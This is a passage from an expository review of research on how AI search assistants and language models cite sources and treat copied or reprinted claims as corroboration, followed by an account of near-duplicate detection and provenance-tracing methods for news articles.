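Journalists usually audit cases where something may go wrong. Computer scientists have built benchmarks that score every citation in a large set of answers, and these give a better idea of average quality.

In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues scored AI search engines and research assistants on 303 questions. Their method splits an answer into statements, records which sources the answer cites for each statement, and checks which sources support that statement. From these records it computes eight measures, including how one-sided and how confident the answer is. Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.

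One of the eight measures, source necessity, comes close to detecting copies, but it penalises repetition even when the sources are independent. It counts how many of the listed sources are needed to cover all of an answer's supported statements. If an assistant cites four rewrites of the wire story for the twelve percent figure, only one is needed, so its score drops. The score would also drop if the assistant cited both the agency and the university team that had inspected its own sample of bridges, because their statements overlap. An assistant that cited only one source for the figure would get the same score whether that source was any of the four rewrites or the agency's report.

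*SourceBench* (2026) scores nearly 4,000 pages that AI systems and Google cited or returned for 100 questions. The criteria include relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and the accountability of the author or owner. These would help to catch a partisan site that hides its owner, but they wouldn't reliably favour the original source. An accurate, recent and neatly presented rewrite in a respected newspaper could score higher than the long agency report it was based on.

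*Cited but Not Verified* scores only whether each link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the facts attributed to it. None of these benchmarks checks where the cited page got its claim.

One commercial audit, by the company Forum AI, does grade the choice of sources. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved only bias or source selection, but the published headline figure doesn't show how many involved source selection.

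To score whether assistants find a claim's origin, a benchmark would need questions whose claims someone had already traced, and a list of acceptable answers. Preparing these is slow, as the 82 pages on spinach suggest. Someone would also have to judge, for each question, whether the origin is the best page to cite, because it isn't always.

### Blocked, badly ranked or passed over

When an audit finds that ChatGPT cited a rewrite of the bridge story instead of the agency's report, the answer alone doesn't show why. The agency's website may have blocked the crawler, the search may have ranked the report too low, or the model may have received the report but not cited it.

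The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, collected more than 2,500 links that AI tools gave in response to 100 questions about the news. City AM reports that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, while Perplexity cited it in 36% of responses and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, used it in 52.5%. According to Press Gazette, a publisher could at the time opt out of Gemini, also a Google product, without affecting its place in Google's search results, but couldn't opt out of AI Overviews on the same terms. Access is therefore a much more likely explanation for the gap between Google's two products than a difference in how their models judge the BBC.

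In the same study, the *Guardian* was the most-cited publisher in both chatbots, with 27% of publisher citations in ChatGPT and 37% in Gemini. Access and licensing deals explain this result less well. The *Guardian* has a deal with OpenAI, but that can't be why Gemini cited it even more heavily.

Allowing an assistant's crawler does not guarantee a publisher a citation. None of the 20 publishers in the Tow Center's second test blocked Copilot's crawler, since blocking it would also have removed them from Bing's search results. Copilot still declined more questions than any other tool. Ten of the publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, and Gemini gave a completely correct answer once. In these cases the fault lay in the search or the model, and the test couldn't determine which.

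Products also change without notice. According to the title of a report listed by Searchable, ChatGPT's answers have linked to websites 8.5 times as often since GPT-6. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, describes falls of up to 90% in ChatGPT's citations of major publishers while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. Because the rankings were stable, the publishers' pages probably hadn't suddenly become worse or harder for everyone to find. OpenAI may have changed its index, its ranking or its model, or some publishers may have changed what they allowed its crawler to fetch.

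Auditors who want to run thousands of questions often use an API, which lets software send requests directly to a model, instead of typing into the product. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that neither OpenAI's API nor Google's results were a full substitute for ChatGPT's own citations. They matched the sites that ChatGPT cited more often than the exact pages. Matching the site may be enough for a study of which brands get mentioned, but source tracing needs the exact page, because one newspaper's site can hold both a reporter's investigation and a rewritten wire story on the same subject.

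The right fix depends on the explanation. If the agency blocks the crawler, only the agency or a deal with it can restore the page. If the search ranks the report too low, a better search engine might find it, or developers might train the model to write better queries. The model's choice between pages is at fault only if the search returned the report and the model cited the rewrite instead. Logs of what each search returned, like those of Chen and Koudas, can identify such cases. But the pages in a real search differ in length, wording, reputation and position all at once, so to find out which difference the model responded to, researchers have to choose the pages themselves and change one thing at a time.

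## Controlled experiments on how models weigh copied evidence

In 2026 several teams ran experiments with pages they had written or chosen, so they knew who had copied whom. They tested for *repetition bias*, a model's tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often in its input. Some also tested whether models discount copies when the pages show who copied whom.

### Reprints and paraphrases

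*Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested models on 80 false claims about invented people, so no model could have seen the claims before. The researchers showed each model either one report of a claim or three word-for-word reprints from different invented outlets, then asked whether the claim was true. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three reprints. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1%.

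Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets rather than the number of reports. When all three reprints came from one outlet, it accepted none of the claims, while phi4 still accepted 62%. But adding reprints and outlets did not always raise acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4 with ten reprints from ten outlets.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three reprints, a rise that could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim after three reports in different words. Different wording can be a sign of separate reporting, but the forty websites that rewrote the wire story about the bridges also used different wording.

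The researchers then added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. With the note, Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims backed by three reprints, while Llama and phi4 showed no significant change. Zero seems too low, because three copies should count for as much as one report, and Gemini Pro had accepted 64% of claims after one report. Requiring the model to answer true or false exaggerates the problem. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after reprints with the note.

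Real questions complicate these experiments because models already lean toward an answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and about nine passages from web pages for each. Naphade first recorded a model's answer when it had no evidence, then gave the model up to ten passages that all opposed that answer. The passages came from different documents in one condition and were paraphrases of a single document in the other.

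| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The rates come from a random sample of 200 of the questions. Treating the two conditions as separate samples gives each gap a margin of error of about nine points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, though all four are in the same direction.

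When Llama was given only one or two passages, different documents changed its answer more often than paraphrases did, but with more passages, paraphrases changed it more often. When the models changed their answers, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

Naphade takes this as evidence that models confuse repetition with consensus. Differences in text quality may explain some of the result. Three quarters of the passages in the collection had a "weak" rating for evidence, and a set of different passages is likely to include some that barely address the question, while ten clean paraphrases of one relevant passage all address it. The passages also carried no publisher or date, and nobody checked whether the different documents were independent. The experiment shows that rewording is persuasive, but not whether a model would discount copies it could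 trace.

Further paraphrases moved Llama less when it started with one passage on each side of the question, and different documents kept more of their influence. Smaller models did not reliably show this improvement.

### One hunch, five pages

Each page in *LaunderBench* lists the other pages it cites, so a model can trace a claim to where it began. The claims are fictional to prevent models from answering from memory.

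In one scenario, the question is the melting point of Karneth bronze, a fictional alloy. Four pages that look like reference works or trade news give the figure as 924 °C and call it well established. All four cite a fifth page, a blog by someone who melts scrap in a garage furnace, never got a clean thermometer reading and has only a hunch. GPT-4o-mini replied that the figure was well established and documented across multiple sources, which the benchmark counts as laundering.

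The 100 scenarios cover 20 subject areas. In some, each page cites the next in a line. In others, every page cites the origin directly, or two chains look separate but end at the same page. The origins are anonymous guesses, personal hunches, unsourced wiki edits, content-farm articles, and fiction or satire that later pages repeated as fact. Claude Opus wrote the scenarios. GPT-5.5 checked that it had no prior knowledge of each claim and that every page led back to one weak origin. The full set of checks rejected about 40% of first drafts.

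A model that doubted everything would get a perfect score on these scenarios, so the benchmark includes a control for 96 of them, in which at least two primary records support the same claim without citing each other. In the control for Karneth bronze, these records are a laboratory's report of its own measurements and an entry in a certified registry.

Each model was prompted to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the answer presented the claim as established, hedged it, traced it to a weak origin or didn't commit to it. Two stronger models agreed with about 98% of its decisions on whether an answer laundered the claim. The majority verdict of five human volunteers matched the judge's on all 72 answers in a sample.

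GPT-4o-mini laundered 96 of the 100 weak-origin claims, and three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, laundered between 62 and 74 each. OpenAI's o3 laundered five, Claude Haiku 4.5 two, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 none. These last five models weren't rejecting everything, since GPT-5.5 accepted 96% of the controls and Opus 92%. Sonnet accepted only 79%, partly because it detected placeholder web addresses on the pages. With a prompt simply to answer the question, it accepted 94 of the 96 controls and still laundered nothing.

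Among the six models that laundered most, 79% of the laundering answers gave agreement between sources as a reason, so these models had used the copies as evidence rather than merely left out a caveat. But when one of the pages carried an editor's note saying the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model on the panel laundered more than 4% of the claims.

### Changing only the links

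In those scenarios, a weak original source usually also sounds weak. A model could reject the melting point because the blogger admits to guessing, without noticing that four other pages depend on him. The benchmark's controlled experiment therefore used 100 pairs of page sets in which every page had the same neutral style. The two sets in a pair differed in only two citation links, which determined whether the claim went back to one registry page or to two separate ones. A model that uses the links should be more willing to call the claim established when it goes back to two pages.

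| Model | Weak-origin claims called established (of 100) | Controls called established | Links-only test: one shared origin (of 100) | Links-only test: two separate origins (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100% | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97% | 76 | 69 |
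| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100% | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96% | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79% | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92% | 0 | 50 |

GPT-5.5 accepted as established 4 of the claims with a shared origin and 93 of those with separate origins. Only o3 and Opus showed a comparably large gap. Haiku had looked nearly perfect on the main test, but here it accepted 68 of the shared-origin claims and 75 of the separate-origin ones, so its low laundering rate came from how the origins were worded. The same is true of Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not on the original panel, accepted 18 of the shared-origin claims and 99 of the separate-origin ones.

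A follow-up changed the wording instead, replacing the registry pages with personal notes that described their own figures as guesses. No model then called more than 4 of 100 claims established, regardless of how the links were arranged. Every model on the panel used the original source's description of itself, but the links were decisive for only three.

This matters outside the benchmark because weak original sources rarely look weak. A press release with a made-up figure reads much like one with a sound figure, and a wire story that dropped the ten-year period from the agency's finding gives no sign that anything is missing. In such cases, a model that relies on tone has little evidence of the problem.

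The difference in links rarely changed the other nine models' answers, but the authors acknowledge that this doesn't prove those models ignored the links. A model may have noticed that everything depended on one registry page and decided that one page was enough, which could be a reasonable standard.

### Recognising a copy and acting on it

Some models that laundered claims could identify the origins when asked. In the links-only test, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named and counted the origins in 84 of the sets with a shared origin and 97 of those with separate origins, but it called 98 claims established in both groups. When asked only to label the kind of sourcing behind each claim in the main scenarios, it correctly labeled all 100 weak origins and all 96 controls, yet it had laundered 29 of the same 100 claims when answering the question.

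One experiment tested what would close this gap by giving GPT-4o-mini progressively more help on 30 scenarios. With the full citation graph, a list of which page cites which, the model still laundered the claim in 22 scenarios. It did so in 6 when it was told which pages were the origins, and in none when it was told that the claim came from a single unverified source or that the sources were circular.

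More structured input doesn't always help a model interpret its sources. When models had to label each source in a chain of retellings, GPT-4o made no mistakes if it read the story as prose, but it labelled 29 of 60 second-hand reports as first-hand when it received a list of who told whom.

The gap between recognizing a wrong answer and declining to use it also appears in tasks that aren't about evaluating sources. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models on problems where a tool or another outside source proposed an answer. In their example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. They measured separately whether a model could spot a wrong answer and whether it would use one. In a set of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

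A model also can't be relied on to report which evidence influenced its answer. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed the passages one at a time to check. The model was right on 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine passages. Participants in Yousif, Aboody and Keil's fourth experiment showed a similar gap between what they said about sources and how they used them.

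### Passing the verdict to another model

In AI research assistants, one model often reads the pages and writes a briefing, and another writes the answer without seeing the pages. *LaunderBench* tested what happens to the judgement about sources when it has to pass from the first model to the second, with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 writing the answers.

GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios when asked. When it then answered from a short briefing it had written, it called 76 of the claims established. With its own label added to the briefing, it called 3 established. Its ordinary summaries had left out the judgement that the claims had weak origins.

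GPT-4o-mini gained much less from its own labels, because it had recognised only 23 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios. All four models then received labels from Claude Opus, which had classified every weak-origin scenario correctly. In 400 answers about weak-origin claims, they never called a claim established, and they accepted all 384 controls. Labels from the cheaper gpt-5-mini also prevented laundering in all 400 answers.

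These perfect scores show that the answering models follow the label, so the authors also tested incorrect labels. They used labels from GPT-4.1-mini, which had misclassified 41 of the weak-origin scenarios as independently sourced. The four answering models wrote 164 answers about those scenarios and called the claim established in 159. They never called it established in the 236 answers written with a correct label. A mistake by the first model therefore almost always carries over into the answer, and the second model can't catch it because it has no pages to check.

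The label's format mattered less than whether it stayed intact. A fixed English sentence worked exactly as well as a structured data field. When Opus was instead told to write a free-form briefing explaining how the claim was grounded, the answering models still laundered no claims, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls because some briefings added unnecessary doubts.

The label also had no option for one sound source that many pages repeat, such as the transport agency's report. Its choices were at least two independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting, or unknown. The released version adds a count of independent sources, but the experiments tested only claims that fitted the original choices. They also passed on one claim at a time, whereas a research report may contain hundreds.

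Cost is one reason to divide the work this way. At July 2026 prices, having Opus label the sources and a cheaper model write the answers cost about $11.40 per 1,000 questions, compared with $12.80 for having Opus answer directly. Using gpt-5-mini as the labeller reduced the cost to about $1.50. But gpt-5-mini laundered none of the claims when it answered by itself, so a separate labelling step makes most sense when several answers reuse the same label.

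### Invented pages and real ones

The laundering rates depend heavily on who wrote the scenarios. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 30 new ones, GPT-4o-mini laundered 11 (37%) and 14 (47%) of them, down from 96%. The five careful models laundered none. The division between careful and careless commercial models is therefore much more reliable than any particular percentage. This also addresses the concern that Opus and GPT-5.5 did well only because they had helped build the test.

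The experiments also included 20 documented cases of circular reporting, such as the extra "Wilhelm" in Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg's name. Given only pages that repeated the false claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Opus presented one. Models may remember from training that these stories were debunked, so the cases are a less clean test than the fictional ones. A second run of ten of the cases added the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim had first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven of the ten as established, the same number as before, and treated the edit as one more source that agreed.

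The authors supplied the pages for all of these tests rather than using live search, and in the main scenarios the origin was always among them. When they ran an open-source research agent against a mock search engine, it never retrieved the origin page. With GPT-4o-mini as its model, the agent laundered all 30 claims, even when the origin was available to find. With Haiku it laundered none, apparently because the pages it retrieved still listed their references.

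Those visible references make the task easier more than any other part of the design does. On the open web, a rewritten story may not link to its source, so an assistant would first have to work out who copied whom from links, dates and similar wording, any of which can be missing or misleading.

### Famous names and early finds

Models respond to who published a page as well as how many pages there are. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured particular outlets.

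Some of this is reasonable. When two stories have the same content, they differ only in the outlet's name, and a reader could sensibly prefer an outlet with a record of checking facts. The models' choices also depended on the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but in 19% for papers on computer vision.

In a second, more worrying experiment, the models chose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about 3,855 real news events, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models picked, though the articles stayed the same. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

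Khan and colleagues' results suggest that models could favor a well-known newspaper's rewrite over the original report from an agency largely unfamiliar to them, although the study didn't test whether models prefer originals to copies. According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a low-credibility source could reverse models' preference for institutional sources.

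Well-known outlet names didn't always make copied reports more convincing. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, phi4 accepted 90% of false claims after three identical reports from invented outlets, but only 55% when the same reports carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News. It accepted 95% when the reports under those names were worded differently from one another. Perhaps phi4 treated identical text from three separate newsrooms as suspicious, though the experiment wasn't designed to show why.

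In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested complete research assistants instead of single models. They ran six, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, on the 100 questions in DeepHalluBench, which were chosen because they tend to cause errors. They report two behaviors that would affect source tracing.

The first is an "Anchor Effect", in which the assistants relied most on what they found early and used far fewer passages from late in a search, even when the later results were more relevant. An assistant that traces a claim backwards will often reach the rewrite first and the agency's report last, so this habit would favour the copy. However, the assistants might have used fewer late passages simply because they had already answered most of the question.

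Zhan and colleagues also found a "Homogeneity Bias" towards information that appears repeatedly. They grouped retrieved passages with similar content and compared small and large groups among the most relevant quarter. The assistants ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, and all six systems ignored a larger share of the small groups.

This comparison doesn't establish that the assistants preferred repeated information. A group counted as used if any passage in it supported something the assistant wrote, so larger groups had more chances to count. An assistant that used a random 16% of passages would ignore 84% of single passages but only 59% of groups of three. The comparison accounted for relevance but not for this effect, and it didn't distinguish copies from independent sources that agreed.

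### Where the results agree, and which models they cover

Across the controlled experiments, many models treated copies as extra support, whether the copies were reprints, paraphrases or pages with visible links to the same origin. The experiments also showed that this effect doesn't grow without limit. Acceptance fell when phi4 and Llama saw ten reprints, and Kawada and Kellis found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than their separate effects would predict.

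The experiments seem to give conflicting results on warnings. Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored a note that all the reports were one source, while GPT-4o-mini nearly always heeded the editor's note in *LaunderBench*. The prompts probably explain part of this. In *LaunderBench*, GPT-4o-mini was asked how well established the claim was. With the prompt cut down to the bare question, it missed the note in 28 of 100 cases instead of 4. The notes also differed. The editor's note called the figure unverified, whereas a reader can accept that several reports are one source and still believe what they say.

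Model generation explains much of the remaining variation, but not all of it. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, laundered almost every claim, and GPT-5.5 laundered none. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in the same week of April 2025, yet they laundered 62%, 5% and 32% of the claims. On the links-only test, o3 also did much better than the newer Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

Reasoning at length before answering, which o3 and o4-mini can do and GPT-4.1 can't, may help, but it isn't enough. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced its laundering only to 89%. Greater size isn't enough either. In Naphade's experiments, larger models changed their views less in response to evidence of any kind, which made them less susceptible to copies but also less responsive to good corrections. Khan and colleagues found that larger models had stronger preferences among outlets.

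According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), a 2023 study found that a model rated repeated statements as more truthful, but that model is no longer available. The 2026 paper tested several models in simulated social media settings and describes the effect as model-dependent.

In complete assistants, how the system organises its searches may matter as much as the model. Zhan and colleagues replaced the model in one open-source assistant with a stronger one and reran 20 questions, and the two habits stayed about as strong. The test was small, covered only one system, and had the same problem with how they measured repetition.

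Recently published experiments may not have tested recent models. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* appeared in November 2026, but two of its four models were small enough to run on a single computer, and the other two were from the Gemini 2.5 generation. *LaunderBench* collected its answers by the end of July 2026 and includes no GPT-6 model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could already tell copies from corroboration when the links were visible, so it would be wrong to conclude from these experiments that the best current models can't. The results for weaker models still matter because developers use cheap models to read pages for more capable ones.

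## Detecting copies and finding the earliest version

The pages in *LaunderBench* listed their references. When pages don't, software has to find the copies and then work out which page came first. Finding copies is much easier than putting them in order, and engineers have long done it to clean up search results and training data.

### Matching word sequences

The usual method splits each text into overlapping sequences of words. The sentence "the agency found that twelve percent of bridges need repair" has ten words, so it contains eight three-word sequences, from "the agency found" to "bridges need repair". Replacing "found" with "said" changes the three sequences that include the word and leaves the other five unchanged.

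*Jaccard similarity* is the number of sequences that two texts share, divided by the number of different sequences that appear in either. The two sentences share five sequences and have three each of their own, for a total of eleven, so their similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. One changed word lowers the similarity this much only because the sentences are short. In a 300-word article, the same edit would leave it at about 0.98. An edit also lowers the similarity more when the sequences are longer. If the software used ten-word sequences, the two sentences would share none.

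Comparing every pair of texts this way soon becomes impractical, since ten million articles make about 50 trillion pairs. *MinHash* speeds up each comparison by reducing each text to a few numbers. It uses a hash function, which turns any word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The software applies the function to every sequence in a text and keeps the smallest result. Each of the eleven different sequences in the two sentences is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. If one of the five shared sequences produces it, both sentences get the same number. Otherwise, they get different numbers. The chance of a match is therefore 5/11, which equals the Jaccard similarity. With twenty different hash functions, each text becomes twenty numbers, and the share that match is a rough estimate of the similarity.

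To avoid comparing every pair of texts, the software can divide the twenty numbers into ten bands of two and examine only pairs that agree on both numbers in at least one band. It can find these pairs by sorting. The two sentences agree on any given band with probability 0.45 squared, or about 0.203. They disagree on all ten with probability 0.797 to the tenth power, or about 0.10, so the software flags them with probability about 0.90.

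| Similarity of the two texts | Chance of a flag with 10 bands of 2 | Chance of a flag with 4 bands of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 61% | 1% |
| 0.45 (the two sentences) | 90% | 8% |
| 0.80 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Larger bands prevent false alarms about unrelated texts, but they miss more copies that someone has edited.

*SimHash* reduces each text to a single string of bits, often 64 of them. It hashes every word sequence in the text, then sets each bit to the value that most of the hashes have at that position. Texts that share most of their sequences get strings that differ in only a few positions. SimHash and MinHash both depend on shared wording, so neither detects copies that have been thoroughly reworded.

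An assistant rarely needs these shortcuts for the pages it has already retrieved. The model that Chen and Koudas studied consulted 26 pages per question on average, which makes only 325 pairs. It could compare every pair in full, or use a slower and more accurate method.

### A test on old newspapers

To measure how accurately a method detects copies, researchers need a collection in which someone has already found every copy. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues built one from American newspapers for *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022). Newspapers reprinted a wire story within a few days or not at all, so annotators could read every front-page article from four days between 1930 and 1974 and group those that came from the same original. Including the training examples, the collection has 27,210 articles and 122,876 pairs of copies.

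The scores below are adjusted Rand indexes, which measure how closely the software's groups match the annotators'. A score of 100 means the groups are identical, and 0 means the agreement is no better than chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MinHash | 73.7 |
| Full comparison of word sequences | 75.0 |
| Neural network trained to match meanings | 70.0 |
| Same network, trained further to recognise copies | 91.5 |
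| Same, with a second network reading the closest pairs together | 93.7 |

Matching word sequences worked poorly because editors had cut the stories to fit and the scanning software had misread letters. Real pairs of copies had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.30 on three-word sequences, and 19% shared no ten-word sequence.

The neural networks turn each article into a long list of numbers, called a learned representation, and compare the lists. Training on labelled pairs pushes the lists for copies closer together and those for other articles further apart. Without this training, the network scored below MinHash, presumably because two reporters covering the same trial write articles with similar meanings even if neither has read the other's. An assistant that relied on similar meaning to find copies could merge the university team's bridge inspection with the agency's and lose the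 only corroboration in the story.

The trained network was also fast enough for large collections. It processed ten million articles in under twelve hours on one graphics processor, while hashing took less than four. Based on hashing, the average reprinted story in that collection appeared in 11.6 places, nearly twice the 6.3 that annotators found in the labelled data. Silcock and colleagues think the hashing figure was probably inflated by articles wrongly matched as copies.

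The old newspapers mostly shortened wire stories and seldom reworded them thoroughly, so the score of 91.5 may not carry over to websites that rewrite a story to make it look new. The researchers also ran the network on about 13 million online news articles, where it found 323,913 groups of copies. Hashing, with much stricter settings, found 30,844, and nobody knows how many copies both methods missed. In samples of the groups that only one method found, 20% of the network's groups were wrong, compared with 44% of hashing's. Many of the network's errors were updated versions of an earlier story.

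### Which page came first

None of these scores shows which text was copied from the other. The two sentences about the bridges share five of eleven sequences whichever came first. Length is a weak hint. If a long article contains nearly all of a short one, an editor probably cut the long one down, but a reporter may have expanded the short one.

Jaccard similarity also fails at the last step of tracing when the source is a long document. Even if every sentence in a 500-word story came from a 100,000-word report, their similarity would be at most 0.005. Grouping documents by Jaccard similarity would therefore put the forty rewrites of the wire story together but leave out the agency's report.

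To work out which article copied which, researchers usually start with publication times. *NewsDeps* (Hamborg, Meschenmoser and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that measures the similarity between articles and draws lines from earlier ones to later ones, with thicker lines for closer matches. In its example of six articles about Ukraine from November 2014, a thick line connects a Reuters story to a CNBC story that kept the opening paragraph word for word and changed the title and a few paragraphs near the end. The tool doesn't detect paraphrased articles, and the paper demonstrates it on two examples without measuring its accuracy.

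The paper's introduction also contains a good exercise in source tracing. It credits a 2010 study with finding that over 80% of articles on the same topic added no new information, but the reference is a 2014 report on how Americans get their news. Either the date or the reference is wrong, or Hamborg and colleagues cited the study second-hand.

In *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, Horne and Adalı (2018) applied the same idea to more than 54,000 political articles that 92 sites published between April and July 2017. They counted two articles as copies if their wording was almost identical, and treated the earlier one as the source. Of the 92 sites, 67 had copied at least one article or published one that another site copied.

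By this rule, a hate site called The Daily Stormer looked like an important news source because it had posted the text of President Trump's speeches almost a day before mainstream outlets did. Those outlets almost certainly didn't copy The Daily Stormer. The text came from the speeches themselves, which were not in the collection. A series about a fund backed by George Soros also appeared on the conspiracy site Infowars days before Fox News ran it under the same reporter's name. Fox may have copied Infowars, or both may have taken the series from an outlet outside the 92.

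Gaps in a collection cause the same problem. *Sampling the News Producers* (Horne, Khedr and Adalı, 2018) rates its dataset's coverage of the Associated Press (AP) at 50%, based on how many two-week periods had AP articles. When an AP story is missing, the first site to reprint it looks like the source.

Publication times can also be wrong, because they come from the publisher's own page. A site can backdate an article, or give it a new date after a small update. The time when a crawler first found a page is harder to fake. Horne and colleagues visited each site twice a day, so they could date an article's appearance to within about half a day. But a search engine's crawler may visit a busy copying site more often than a small newspaper, and so find the copy before the original.

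Bylines, which name an article's writer, help less than one might expect. Horne and Adalı often found identical articles on two sites under the same writer's name, usually with no mention of the other site. Many of these writers did work for both sites. However, the researchers suspected The D.C. Clothesline, which typically leans right, of faking contributions from writers at Activist Post, which typically leans left.

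Many copiers credit their source. True Pundit republished more than 160 articles from The Daily Caller, which offers its work free to other publishers, and credited it each time. Copying without credit was less common but widespread. Infowars and Veterans Today, for example, took articles from the Russian state outlet RT without saying so. Even an honest credit line may name only the immediate source, so each of the forty rewriters could credit the wire service and never mention the agency.

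A credit line also proves little by itself, because anyone can write one. Kawada and Kellis make this point formally for messages that reach a model from a user or a tool such as a calculator. If a forger can write the same text as the real source, the text alone can't establish where it came from. A model that gives extra trust to messages labelled as tool output also gives it to anyone who can write the label. A web page headed "Source: national transport agency" has the same weakness. Reliable proof has to come from outside the text, such as from a cryptographic signature.

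Links are more useful than bare names because the assistant can open the linked page and look for the claim. But writers can link to a page they never used, or fail to link to the one they did use. A link can even point from the source of a claim to someone who repeated it. For example, the lichen expert Vernon Ahmadjian cited Larson for a figure that Larson had heard from Ahmadjian.

Silcock and colleagues' annotators didn't treat a shared quotation as proof of copying, since two reporters may have attended the same press conference. A shared quotation is more useful evidence when one page has a longer version of it, because the page with the shorter version can't have supplied the missing words.

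Shared errors, the clue that manuscript editors rely on, disappear when a careful writer corrects them. New errors can also appear outside the text that the software compares. In Horne and Adalı's study, about 59% of the word-for-word copies had a changed headline. *USA Today* reported that Trey Gowdy, the new chair of a congressional committee, planned to play down its Russia investigation. Freedom Daily reprinted the article but claimed in the headline that he had exposed a "Massive Scam By Hillary And Obama". Software that compares only the main text would correctly identify the two articles as copies, but someone who reads only the headlines would see two different claims.

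The clues are much stronger together. If a rewrite credits the wire service, links to its story, appeared an hour later and lacks a detail that the wire story includes, copying is by far the best explanation. A site can hide its source by removing the credit and link and changing the date, so the method works best on sites that copy openly.

### Tracing claims across different wording

Two pages can make the same claim without sharing a single three-word sequence. In *Who said it, and Why?*, Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020) proposed tracing the claim itself with a "provenance graph". Each point in the graph is a source and what it stated. Arrows run from earlier statements to the later ones they influenced, and labels describe the relation, such as repeating, paraphrasing, supporting or contradicting.

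Their example is the false claim that Facebook will soon charge its users. Several pages repeat the claim, which traces back to a story on National Report, a fake news site, about a fee of $2.99 a month. To build such a graph automatically, their system searches for passages about the claim and identifies the source each one names. It then merges different names for the same source, such as "NY Post" and "nypost.com", and classifies how the statements are related.

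The researchers tested the second step on 535 documents in which people had marked who held each opinion. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped with at least half the words of the right one. About 72% of the sources the best version named were correct, and it found 81% of the sources people had marked. Together, these figures give an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. A more conventional method that labelled each word scored 0.40.

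They then took 495 questions from the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, retrieved Google's top ten results for each, and used a majority vote across the sources to decide whether the claim was true. In one version, each page counted as one vote. In another, only the sources at the start of the graph counted, so several pages that quoted one person added only one vote. Voting by graph was more accurate than voting by page, although the paper shows the accuracies only in a bar chart.

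This is the counting rule that Langlois and Seignobos recommended, but the system can apply it only when pages name their sources. The researchers left the influence of uncredited sources for later work. If the forty sites rewrote the wire story without mentioning it, the system would treat each as the start of its own chain and count it in full. The test also measured whether the final verdict was right, not whether the system had found the claim's true origin.

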